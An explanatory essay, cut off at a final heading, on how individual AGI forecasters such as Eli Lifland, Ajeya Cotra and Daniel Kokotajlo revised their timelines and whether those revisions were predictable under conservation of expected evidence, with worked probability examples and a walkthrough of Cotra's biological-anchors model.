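# How individual AGI forecasters revised their dates, and whether the revisions were predictable

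## Which forecasters revised their dates, and why the direction matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all purely cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and since 2020 several of them have published forecasts and then revised them, often several times in a row in the same direction. A revision here means a change between two dated, published forecasts by the same person about the same or nearly the same milestone. Careful forecasters should not be able to predict which way, on average, their own next revision will go, so these histories offer a test of how people reason about AGI, and the test can start before anyone knows the true date.

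Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who reached first place on the platform INFER and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In 2021 his median date for AGI, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of arriving, was 2060. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, 2035 in mid-2024, 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. Lifland's own research group, the AI Futures Project, compiled this history in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), using public statements, an internal survey and his recollections.

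Lifland had reasons for most of these steps. AI systems improved much faster than he had predicted on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. GPT-4 probably played a part in the 2024 figure, though he says he forgets exactly why he moved. Early versions of a forecasting model he was helping to build gave earlier dates than he had expected. Each of these looks like a sensible response to news when taken alone, but that doesn't explain why all five steps went the same way.

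A reader raised much the same point in a 2022 comment on Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. The surprises all seemed to be in the direction of faster progress, the reader wrote, so human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. Lifland replied that a few data points did not justify a strong update. He cited an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, which had found weak signs that users expected too much progress. Over the next three years, his median moved another 19 years earlier. The reader was right about the direction, but that alone does not make Lifland's reply unreasonable, since he had evidence on the other side.

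The run then ended. Lifland moved to 2033 in July 2025 and to 2035 that November, before turning back towards sooner dates in 2026.

### The forecasters

Ajeya Cotra wrote the most influential forecast of 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. She compared the computing power that developers could afford with estimates, based on brains and evolution, of how much they would need. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that this gave a median of about 2050 and a roughly 15% chance by 2036. She now works at METR, which measures AI abilities. She has since moved her dates earlier, and one of her posts this year was titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

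Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*. He writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, compares them with what happens, and since 2025 has also used the group's quantitative models. His median date for AGI fell from roughly 2050 in early 2020 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and has since moved both earlier and later. Lifland started from Cotra's estimate, added uncertainty, and pushed the date later because he expected data bottlenecks. His later forecasts rely on models of how quickly AI will speed up AI research.

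Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, by contrast, have barely changed their dates. Kurzweil, an inventor and author, has long predicted human-level AI in 2029 by extrapolating the exponential growth of computing power. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has for well over a decade given even odds of AGI by around 2028, also taking the growth of computing into account.

These forecasters read and persuade each other, so their records are not independent. Lifland credited Kokotajlo's work with part of his 2022 revision and thinks Cotra's update may have influenced a later one. He attributed his mid-2024 revision partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median later by one year and named an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic as the main reason. A shift by all three in the same direction may therefore be much weaker evidence than three independent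 revisions would be.

### Medians, modes and probabilities by a date

A forecast of AGI is a probability distribution over dates, including distant dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Forecasters usually publish only a summary of it, such as the median (the date with half the probability before it), the mode (the most likely year), or the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year (for example, 15% by 2036).

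In the invented forecast below, the forecaster responds to disappointing news by moving ten percentage points of probability from 2028–2031 to later years.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year, before the news | Chance by the end of that year, before | Chance of arrival in that year, after the news | Chance by the end of that year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
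| 2028 | 12% | 27% | 9% | 24% |
| 2029 | 10% | 37% | 7% | 31% |
| 2030 | 8% | 45% | 6% | 37% |
| 2031 | 6% | 51% | 4% | 41% |
| 2032 | 5% | 56% | 6% | 47% |
| 2033 | 4% | 60% | 5% | 52% |
| Later or never | 40% | | 48% | |

Someone who followed only the mode would miss this forecaster's revision, because the mode stays at 2027. The median moves from 2031 to 2033. The probability of AGI by the end of 2030 drops from 45% to 37%, while the probability by the end of 2027 is unchanged.

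This kind of confusion has affected press coverage of *AI 2027*. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then, the title had led readers to take 2027 as the prediction. The AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 that several newspapers had compared the old mode with newer medians or model outputs. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and measuring from 2027 instead adds a year to the delay.

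Converting a probability by a given year into a median also takes guesswork. Kokotajlo's earliest recorded forecast, from 2018, was a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. In its history, the group converts this to a median of "something like 2070", but a 30% chance by 2040 fits many medians, depending on how the other 70% is spread. The first changes in his series are therefore much less certain than the later ones.

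### Different targets have different dates

Forecasters have also predicted different milestones. In 2020, Cotra forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She interpreted this as the world economy growing ten times faster. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, used the same term for AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future. Lifland's 2060 figure followed Karnofsky's dates.

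The AI Futures Project now defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an AI company has reached AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

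A forecast date can depend more on the target than on years of news. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* records that on 31 October 2022 the Metaculus median was 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. In 2020 Lifland gave a Metaculus median of 2041 for "weakly general AI", and a year later he gave 2060 for transformative AI. The 19-year gap probably overstates his revision, because he believes his 2020 date for full AGI was probably later than 2041. Between January and April 2026 he moved his AC median from early 2032 to mid-2030, and he made his TED-AI median, which had been January 2035, about a year and a half earlier. Comparing January's TED-AI date with April's AC date would suggest a revision of about four and a half years, three times the actual one.

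A change of target can explain only part of the shift from 2060 to 2031. The early figures are for transformative AI and the later ones for AGI, so some of the drop from 2050 to 2038 may come from the switch. The switch can't explain the revisions from 2038 to 2031, because those figures are all for AGI.

A forecaster's date can also move because the conditions attached to it change. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had explicitly assumed no slowdown. In its update that month, the project chose to forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That change alone would give an earlier date for any member who had been allowing for regulation.

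The same news can also matter more for one forecast target than for another. In November 2026 METR reported that AI was greatly accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts this as evidence about automating AI research. But he denies that it shows how quickly automated researchers would lead to AI that beats experts in every other field, because that step may depend on data from outside AI research. On his view, a forecaster could reasonably move the date for automated AI research much earlier and barely change the date for superintelligence.

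### Three questions about a revision

Under conservation of expected evidence, the principle behind the puzzle, a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036 but expects next year's results to raise that to 30% on average. That expectation is based on what the forecaster already knows, so they should say 30% now.

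The rule applies to the average change, so a forecaster can follow it and still make many small revisions in one direction, as long as a rare large revision in the other direction would balance them. The rule also applies to probabilities, so a median date doesn't have to follow it exactly. A string of revisions in one direction is therefore a reason to examine a forecaster's reasoning more closely, though it doesn't prove an error.

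Nobody can yet say whether an AGI forecast was wrong, and even the arrival date will only partly settle the question. The dates Lifland took from Karnofsky in 2021 included a more than 10% chance of AGI by 2036. If AGI arrives in 2029, Lifland's median will have been three decades too late, but he will have called the outcome unlikely rather than impossible. A forecast that was never revised can also be wrong, as Kurzweil's might prove to be.

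The dated record can show whether a forecaster's revisions shared a direction, provided that the target and the type of summary stay the same. Lifland's five revisions up to April 2025 all went in the same direction. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would agree about one time in sixteen. This is suggestive at most, because the count stops just before he reversed direction, and because people notice long runs and overlook short ones.

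Whether anyone could have predicted the direction of a revision beforehand is the question that bears on rationality. It is also the hardest to answer, because it depends on what information was available on the day of each forecast. Five revisions toward sooner dates could all be responses to genuine surprises. Revisions in both directions can also be predictable. If a forecaster overreacts to every new model and then retreats a few months later, an observer could have predicted each retreat.

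In the latest round of revisions, people agree on the second question but disagree on the third. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They treat the report as a real surprise. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a probability under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one they now infer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but thinks much of the news was old. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he writes that many of these updates look like people "fixing their failure to update previously", since the AI companies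 had already been describing their internal pace. The forecast of under 4% fits both accounts, because the acceleration may have been unlikely given the evidence, or the model may have left out evidence its builders could have used.

### Why individuals and not averages

Surveys and forecasting websites offer far more data than a handful of individuals, but their averages can move even when nobody has changed their mind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined five model-based forecasts, giving Cotra's half the weight, and got a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Leaving out one of the other four, which starts from base rates and gave only 11%, raises the average to roughly a third without changing any of the remaining forecasts.

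The membership of a crowd also changes. Brendan Halstead published his first forecasts with the AI Futures Project in August 2026, which would have shifted any average of the team's dates even if Kokotajlo and Lifland had kept theirs the same. Averages can also hide revisions, when one member's move to an earlier date cancels out another's move to a later one. The rule about expected changes applies to a person who remembers what they knew last time, so it need not hold for an average over a changing group.

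Individual records have weaknesses too. They are short, with five steps in Lifland's and not many more changes of median in Kokotajlo's since 2020. Each man also chose when to publish, often just after something had surprised him.

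## What rational updating allows and forbids

Conservation of expected evidence follows from the ordinary rules of probability in a couple of lines. Take the claim that AGI will arrive by 2036, and suppose a forecaster will find out over the next year whether AI progress keeps to its trend or stalls. AGI by 2036 could follow either outcome, so its probability today is the sum of two parts:

P(AGI by 2036) = P(AGI by 2036 | trend) × P(trend) + P(AGI by 2036 | stall) × P(stall)

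The vertical bar means "given", and the equation is the law of total probability. A forecaster who updates rationally will adopt P(AGI by 2036 | trend) as their new probability if the trend continues, and P(AGI by 2036 | stall) if it doesn't. The right-hand side is therefore the average of the probabilities they might hold next year, weighted by how likely each is. So E[P(later)] = P(now), where E stands for that weighted average.

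Suppose the forecaster thinks the trend has an 80% chance of continuing. They would give AGI by 2036 a 45% chance if it continues and a 20% chance if it stalls. Their probability today has to be 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20%, which is 40%. It will probably rise by five points next year, but the one-in-five chance of a 20-point drop makes the expected change zero.

The argument also holds with ten possible outcomes or ten years of revisions. At every step, the expected next probability equals the current one, so the sequence is a martingale.

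Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). An entry on the forum LessWrong lists its older names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. Yudkowsky opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and complained in 1631 that accusers treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt. Under the rule, if a virtuous life makes guilt more likely, a wicked life must make it less likely. Similarly, a forecaster who moves their AGI date earlier after every impressive model has to move it later when a model disappoints.

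### Random walks and skew

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single AI system that could play games and handle language, and forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates for weak AGI sharply earlier. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) collects Yudkowsky's scornful remarks. He wrote that a slightly better reasoner spends a lifetime watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", after making the same updates six years earlier. In return, he wrote, the reasoner's own beliefs can be "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had published no scored forecasts, so nobody could check whether he had been ahead.

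Two replies under Jotto999's post disagreed about whether Gato was news. Kokotajlo thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. David Johnston, who was forecasting on the question, had moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, and Gato did that. Both could be right, since a system can reveal little new about what AI can do and still settle a doubt about what researchers will choose to build.

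Yudkowsky's remark also includes a general claim about how rational beliefs change. If rational probabilities moved like the simplest random walk, in which the next step is as likely to go up as down, five revisions in the same direction would be hard to defend. Gregory Lewis replied in a 2022 essay that they needn't move this way, because only the average change has to be zero. Frequent small moves in one direction can balance rare large moves in the other. Lewis calls this skew, and it makes the direction of the next revision predictable.

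In Lewis's example, a forecaster in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Most of what they know favours Macron, so they expect the next thing they learn to favour him too. If it does, they go up to 63%. If it doesn't, they are more surprised, so they move further, down to 54%. These figures satisfy the rule if good news for Macron has a two-thirds chance, because a two-thirds chance of gaining three points balances a one-third chance of losing six. The forecaster can't go to 63% in advance, because the good news might not come.

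The odds that the next revision will be upward depend on the kind of evidence, though, and Lewis makes the tilt sound more general than it is. Suppose Macron is at 60% and the next evidence is a poll that has a 55% chance of pointing to the eventual winner, whoever that is. The poll has a 51% chance of favouring Macron. A good poll would raise him to 64.7% and a bad one would lower him to 55.1%, so his forecast is almost as likely to fall as to rise. Lewis's figures require evidence that usually raises the forecast a little but occasionally lowers it a lot, as in a campaign where a scandal might break on any day.

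News about AI could have that shape too. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who expects an AI catastrophe unless researchers find a way to make AI safe. This person's probability of catastrophe rises slightly with each month that passes without a solution, and would fall sharply if a solution were proven. A forecaster who expects AGI unless research stalls is in a similar position. If the forecaster who starts at 40% has an 80% chance each year of a five-point rise and a 20% chance of a 20-point fall, the chance of five rises in a row, which would take them to 65%, is about one in three. If rises and falls were equally likely, it would be one in 32.

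Lewis is right about the mathematics. A symmetric random walk satisfies the rule, but so do many other processes, and a probability can't behave like a symmetric walk for long because someone at 95% can rise by at most five points but fall by up to 95. The same confusion came up in the comments on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, where one commenter asked why beliefs about AI should follow Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, when the rule only requires a martingale. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay also allows for skew, so his 2022 remark is more fairly read as a jibe about one Metaculus question than as a general mathematical claim.

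A run of revisions in one direction is still some evidence of underreaction, because people who update too little produce such runs more often than people who update correctly. One reader of Lewis's essay guessed that the Metaculus pattern was about twice as likely to come from sluggish forecasters as from rational ones, but admitted to making the number up. On that guess, someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now give sluggishness a two-in-three probability.

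Being ahead of the crowd proves even less. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the crowd correctly says 90%, while a bolder forecaster says 99% to all of them. Nine of the ten events happen. In those nine cases the crowd drifts up towards the bold forecaster, who can then claim to have seen them coming. But the bold forecaster has the worse Brier score (a standard measure of forecasting error, where lower is better), at 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180, because the one confident miss adds more error than the nine correct forecasts save.

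A trend in someone's beliefs also doesn't show where they ought to end up. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* described a person who hears several acquaintances, one after another, say they have come to believe something. Each announcement seems to deserve a small update. But if the acquaintances are all relying on the same evidence, or on each other, the listener has counted the same evidence several times and should partly reverse those updates. Since AGI forecasters influence each other, five revisions towards sooner dates could mean that a forecaster moved too slowly, or that they moved too far on evidence they had already used.

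### Why medians can drift

The rule doesn't apply to medians, which can drift a long way in a foreseeable direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a fast world, where AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2026 to 2036, and a 40% chance to a slow world, where it is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2056 to 2096. The forecaster will soon learn which world is real.

Their median today is about 2034, because 50 of the fast world's 60 percentage points fall by then. If they learn that the world is fast, which they think more likely than not, their median moves to 2031. If they learn that it is slow, their median moves to 2076. So they can rationally predict that their median will probably move earlier. Their probability of AGI by 2036 is 60% now and will become 100% or 0%, which average to 60% when weighted by their likelihood.

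Reversing the weights reverses the prediction.

| Chance of the fast world | Median today | Median if the world is fast | Median if the world is slow | Average of the two later medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2034 | 2031 (60% chance) | 2076 (40% chance) | 2049 |
| 40% | 2063 | 2031 (40% chance) | 2076 (60% chance) | 2058 |

A forecaster who gives the fast world only a 40% chance has a median near 2063, and it will probably move later. Neither forecaster's median equals the average of the medians they may hold later. A forecaster's mean date does equal the average of their possible later means, and in this example the figures in the last column are also today's mean dates. Forecasters rarely publish a mean, perhaps because any chance that AGI never arrives makes it infinite.

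With this kind of skew, someone who already expects AGI soon can steadily shorten their forecast and still be updating rationally, though in this example a median of 2034 can shorten by only three years. Someone with a distant median, however, should usually expect their date to move later. They could still end up at 2031 without having done anything wrong, since they gave that outcome a 40% chance, but they couldn't say they had expected it.

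A median can also exaggerate how much somebody has changed their mind. At a 45% chance of the fast world, the median is close to 2060, and at 55% it is about 2035. A ten-point change moves the date by about 25 years because very little probability lies in between. Many real forecasts have a long stretch of years with little probability, though not an empty 20-year gap, and a median crossing that stretch will move quickly on modest evidence. The test therefore works better on changes in the probability of AGI by a fixed year than on changes in the median.

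### How far a probability can climb

Skew can explain a run of rises, but it can't make an arbitrarily large rise likely. If a coherent forecaster gives a claim probability p today, the chance that they will ever give it a higher probability q is at most p/q. Someone at 20% should see at most a one-in-two chance of ever reaching 40%, and at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 60%.

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 20% probability but thinks they have an even chance of raising it to 60% one day. If their reasoning is sound, the claim comes true in at least 60% of the futures in which they reach 60%. Those are half of all futures, so the claim comes true in at least 30% of the total, which contradicts the forecaster's starting probability of 20%. In general, a forecaster who starts at p has at most a p/q chance of ever reaching a higher probability q.

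A result by the mathematicians Sergiu Hart and Yosef Rinott shows when a forecaster can come right up to this limit. For a single piece of evidence, Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, derive an equation that amounts to this:

P(landing on q) = (p/q) × P(landing on q, if the claim is true)

The last term is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the limit follows. The forecaster reaches that limit when they would be certain to get to q if the claim were true.

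A forecaster who fears a wall in AI research fits this description. Suppose they think AGI will arrive by 2036 if, and only if, research goes ten years without hitting a wall, and they put the risk of a wall at 15% a year. Their probability of AGI by 2036 is then 0.85^10, or just under 20%. After five years without a wall, it is 44%. It has more than doubled in five yearly increases, each of which they thought 85% likely. At the start, the chance of getting through those five years was also 44%, which is the most the bound allows.

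A forecaster with a distant median may have a defence for moving it earlier year after year, if they expected AI progress to hit a wall and it didn't. But they would have to name the wall and show that hitting it would have reduced their probability of AGI by 2036 to almost zero. They should also have thought, before the five years began, that AI progress was slightly more likely than not to hit it.

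The bound also limits the chance that a forecaster's median will move to an early date. A median falls in or before 2036 exactly when the forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is at least 50%, so the chance that the median ever comes that early is at most twice the probability they now give to AGI by then. Cotra's 15% by 2036, for instance, allowed at most a 30% chance that her median would ever move to 2036 or earlier. The limit holds for a year and a probability level chosen in advance, but someone who searches many forecasters' records for the steepest rises in probability will find some that looked improbable at the start.

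### When a predictable revision is a fault

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a 2023 essay that he had noticed a pattern in himself and others. When a company released a new AI model, they became much more worried that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, even if the model was about as good as they had expected. He was writing about the probability of catastrophe, but the reasoning applies equally to AGI dates.

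Carlsmith accepts that some revisions can be predictable and still rational. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Their probability now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%, even though they will probably raise it to 50% when the model comes out.

The fault appears when a person wrongly estimates their future reaction. Before GPT-6 is released, the same person might say that a scary smart GPT-6 would put them at only 20%, which gives 18% overall. When the model arrives, they are at 50% instead. Carlsmith shows how somebody could exploit this with a bet. The person agrees now that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. They expect to value the ticket at $20 by then, so the price looks good. But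 when the time comes they value it at $50 and have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith's explanation is that people accept a forecast intellectually but don't feel its force until they see what it predicted. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when they did. His published estimates had a similar problem. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply that he would put the risk at about 8% once such systems existed. On reflection he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By the p/q bound, he should have given an increase that large less than a 50% chance.

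An AGI forecaster can run the same check on a date. They write down the chance that next year's models will manage some task, then their probability of AGI by 2036 if the models succeed and if they fail. If the average of those two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, doesn't equal their current probability, at least one of the figures is wrong. This catches an error that a published median doesn't show, since someone can say they expect rapid progress and still hold a date that only makes sense if progress is slow.

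All this holds only if the forecaster trusts their later judgement. Someone afraid of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. On AI, Carlsmith usually trusts his future judgement over his current one, because he will have seen more by then. A forecaster who expects to get carried away by the excitement around a product launch might reasonably trust their current judgement instead.

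Sometimes a person can predict that their estimate will probably move away from the outcome they expect. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. They therefore put their risk of death at 8%. A mile down, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, even though they expect to survive. The rise is only two points, so the example doesn't justify jumping to 50% on seeing no sign.

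Carlsmith is firm that none of this is a reason to stick to an old number. A forecaster who realises that an earlier estimate was far too low should drop it, even if the size of the change makes their past self look foolish. A large and foreseeable jump in a revision history therefore counts against the earlier forecast, though the jump itself may be sensible.

### Foresight and hindsight

A forecaster before the event and a historian after it will see the same honest revisions differently. Hart and Rinott illustrate this with two characters who are both right, given what they know. Alice doesn't know whether a claim is true, and on average she expects her probability to stay where it is. Carroll knows that the claim is true, so he expects Alice's probability to rise, because true claims tend to produce evidence in their favour.

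*Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* (Bayesian Spectacles) gives a simple numerical example. A person assigns a claim a 50% probability. On average, the coming evidence will raise that to 60% if the claim is true and lower it to 40% if it is false. Because the person thinks both cases are equally likely, their expected change is zero. Someone who knows the claim is true would expect the person's probability to rise by ten points. Further evidence would raise it again on average, and the record would start to look like steady movement towards the truth.

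Anyone reading AGI forecasts from 2020 today is partly in Carroll's position. AGI hasn't arrived, but the reader knows how the intervening years went. If those years contained a lot of evidence for early AGI, even perfect forecasters would mostly have moved their dates earlier, so the reader can infer very little about actual forecasters' reasoning from the fact that they did the same. It is more useful to ask how likely the forecasters thought such years were. A forecaster who gave rapid progress a 40% chance and then saw it has had an ordinary surprise. One who gave it 2% was either very unlucky or chose the number badly, and we can't tell which from a single history.

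Hart and Rinott show, however, that a forecaster's honest beliefs can move away from the truth on average, as judged by a historian who knows *how* the claim came true. Their example has three equally likely states of the world, which can be read as AGI scenarios. In the first, AGI doesn't arrive by 2036, and the chance that next year looks strong is 3/8. In the second, AGI arrives by then after steady and visible progress, and the chance is 3/4. In the third, it arrives by then through a late breakthrough after some lean years, and the chance is 1/2.

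The forecaster starts with a two-thirds probability of AGI by 2036. A strong year raises it to 77% and a weak one lowers it to 55%. If the late breakthrough is actually coming, strong and weak years are equally likely, so the forecaster's probability falls slightly on average, to 65.7%. A rational forecaster should therefore be expected to lose a little confidence in AGI by 2036 even though, in this scenario, it will arrive by then.

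Over longer sequences, the path can be more irregular. Hart and Rinott (2022), in a second paper titled *Posterior Probabilities*, study how belief in a false hypothesis changes as evidence accumulates. With only two hypotheses, the false one's average probability falls at each step. With more than two, it can rise for a while, and even in simple coin-tossing problems it can rise and fall many times. A false hypothesis close to the truth tends to gain probability at first, because early evidence doesn't distinguish the two. For example, if AGI will arrive in 2031, a forecaster may become more confident in 2033 for several years before the evidence is precise enough to count against it. A reversal in someone's dates, such as Lifland's in 2025, is therefore no more a sign of bad reasoning than a steady trend is.

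### Changing one's mind by thinking

Forecasters sometimes revise their dates without new data, because they have built a better model, noticed a consideration they had missed, or worked through the consequences of what they already believed. The derivation at the start of this section doesn't cover these cases, because standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every logical conclusion from their beliefs and so can't learn anything by thinking.

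The rule should still apply in some form to a question like whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Before calculating the digit, a sensible person gives this a 10% chance. They know the calculation will move their estimate to 0% or 100%, but they have no reason to expect it to raise the estimate on average. If they had such a reason, their estimate should already be above 10%.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) makes this precise by treating a reasoner's probabilities as market prices, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader using an efficient computer program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader who could tell that prices would drift upwards would buy now and sell later, so a logical inductor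 has to remove such drifts. The paper's "No Expected Net Update" theorem states that a logical inductor's current probability for a statement approximately equals the probability it expects to reach after thinking for longer.

That alone isn't enough for good reasoning. Someone could give a statement a 50% probability and expect to become certain that it's true if it's false, and certain that it's false if it's true. Their expected future probability would still be 50%, but they would be right to distrust their future beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a separate result about self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 70%, it gives the statement at least 70% now.

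Both guarantees hold only in the long run, and according to the paper, a logical inductor may approach them very slowly. A person who has thought seriously about AGI for two years and published three forecasts is still far from the long run. Their forecasts may well drift as they learn the subject, in a direction an expert could have predicted. The theorem describes an ideal they can aim for, but it doesn't prove that an early drift was irrational.

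Someone who keeps swinging between the same two views is easier to fault. Carlsmith reports that catastrophe seems hard to avoid on some days, while on others the argument for it looks far-fetched. Grace suggested that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. By the p/q bound, a coherent reasoner at 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven-eighths chance of ever returning to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is below half a percent. Someone who expects their estimate to go back and forth every few weeks would do better to settle on a number in between.

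An AGI forecaster who believes that a more careful model would give an earlier date should move their forecast some of the way toward that date before building the model. A single surprise, such as the one Lifland got from his early modelling, is consistent with the rule. But if each new version of a model kept giving an earlier date than the last, its builder would have good reason to expect the next version to do the same.

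## Ajeya Cotra's revisions since the 2020 biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra has moved her dates earlier several times since 2020 and has usually explained why. Her first forecast came from a model she called biological anchors, which calculates a date from four inputs. Readers can therefore check which inputs she later changed and which turned out to be wrong.

### How the 2020 model produced a date

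Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer chip performs. She had to estimate how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms would reduce that number, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much a developer would pay.

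Nobody had trained a transformative AI, so she had no direct evidence for the first number. She used the brain as a guide in six ways, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lays out. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and has a median of about 10^28 FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, and comes to about 10^41 FLOP, ten trillion times more. Cotra gave these two extremes only 5% and 10% of the weight.

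Three anchors based on neural networks share 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra assumed that the AI does about as much computation per second as a brain, then estimated how much experience it needs in training. That depends heavily on what she called the effective horizon length, which is how long the AI has to work before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback in about a second, but an AI learning to run experiments might wait hours or weeks. Training computation rises in proportion to the horizon, so a one-hour horizon takes 3,600 times as much as a one-second horizon.

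The sixth anchor assumes the AI has as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. This gives an estimate of about 10^33 FLOP, and Cotra gave the anchor 10% of the weight. She assigned the last 10% to the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

For the other three inputs, she extended trends. She assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She expected better algorithms to halve the FLOP needed at about the same pace, and spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly after that.

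Suppose training requires 10^33 FLOP. At 2020 prices, that would cost $10 quadrillion, far more than the world economy produces in a year. Over 20 years, the price of computation halves eight times, and so does the amount of computation needed. Together these trends cut the cost about 65,000-fold, to roughly $150 billion in 2040. The cost falls to about $10 billion by 2045 and $600 million by 2050. If $10 billion is the most any developer will pay, the forecast date is 2045.

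Cotra repeated this calculation for the whole range of possible requirements. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the chance that the true requirement is below what developers can buy by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her own forecast was similar, with a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

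When Cotra posted her report as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the main graphs around. Holden Karnofsky, then her colleague, found it the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he also said its complexity and many uncertain assumptions made it less reliable.

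### The revision of August 2022

In 2022, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her date for a 15% chance was six years earlier than in her 2020 forecast, and her median was ten years earlier.

She also worked out how strong the evidence behind this change would have to be. Under Bayes' rule, a person's new odds equal their old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For transformative AI by 2036, that gives:

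(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) = 0.538 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 3.05

To justify Cotra's revision for 2036, what she had learned since 2020 had to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. For 2050, where she moved from 50% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5. The revision was therefore mostly about whether transformative AI would arrive early or late in the middle decades of the century.

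A threefold change in odds is not extreme. By the p/q bound, a coherent forecaster at 15% can have up to a 43% chance of one day reaching 35%, so this revision alone doesn't show bad reasoning.

The figures were also rough. Cotra wrote that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on a different day in 2020, and that she wouldn't be surprised by further large changes. Her new forecast implied a 10% chance by 2026, which readers found odd because it left only five percentage points for the four years to 2030 and 20 for the next six. Cotra agreed that the 2026 figure looked a bit too high. Readers also asked why her probability rose by almost four points a year before 2040 and by one point a year afterwards. She replied that the boom in spending on computation couldn't last, so progress would slow if the boom ended without producing transformative AI.

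### Thought, news and a correction

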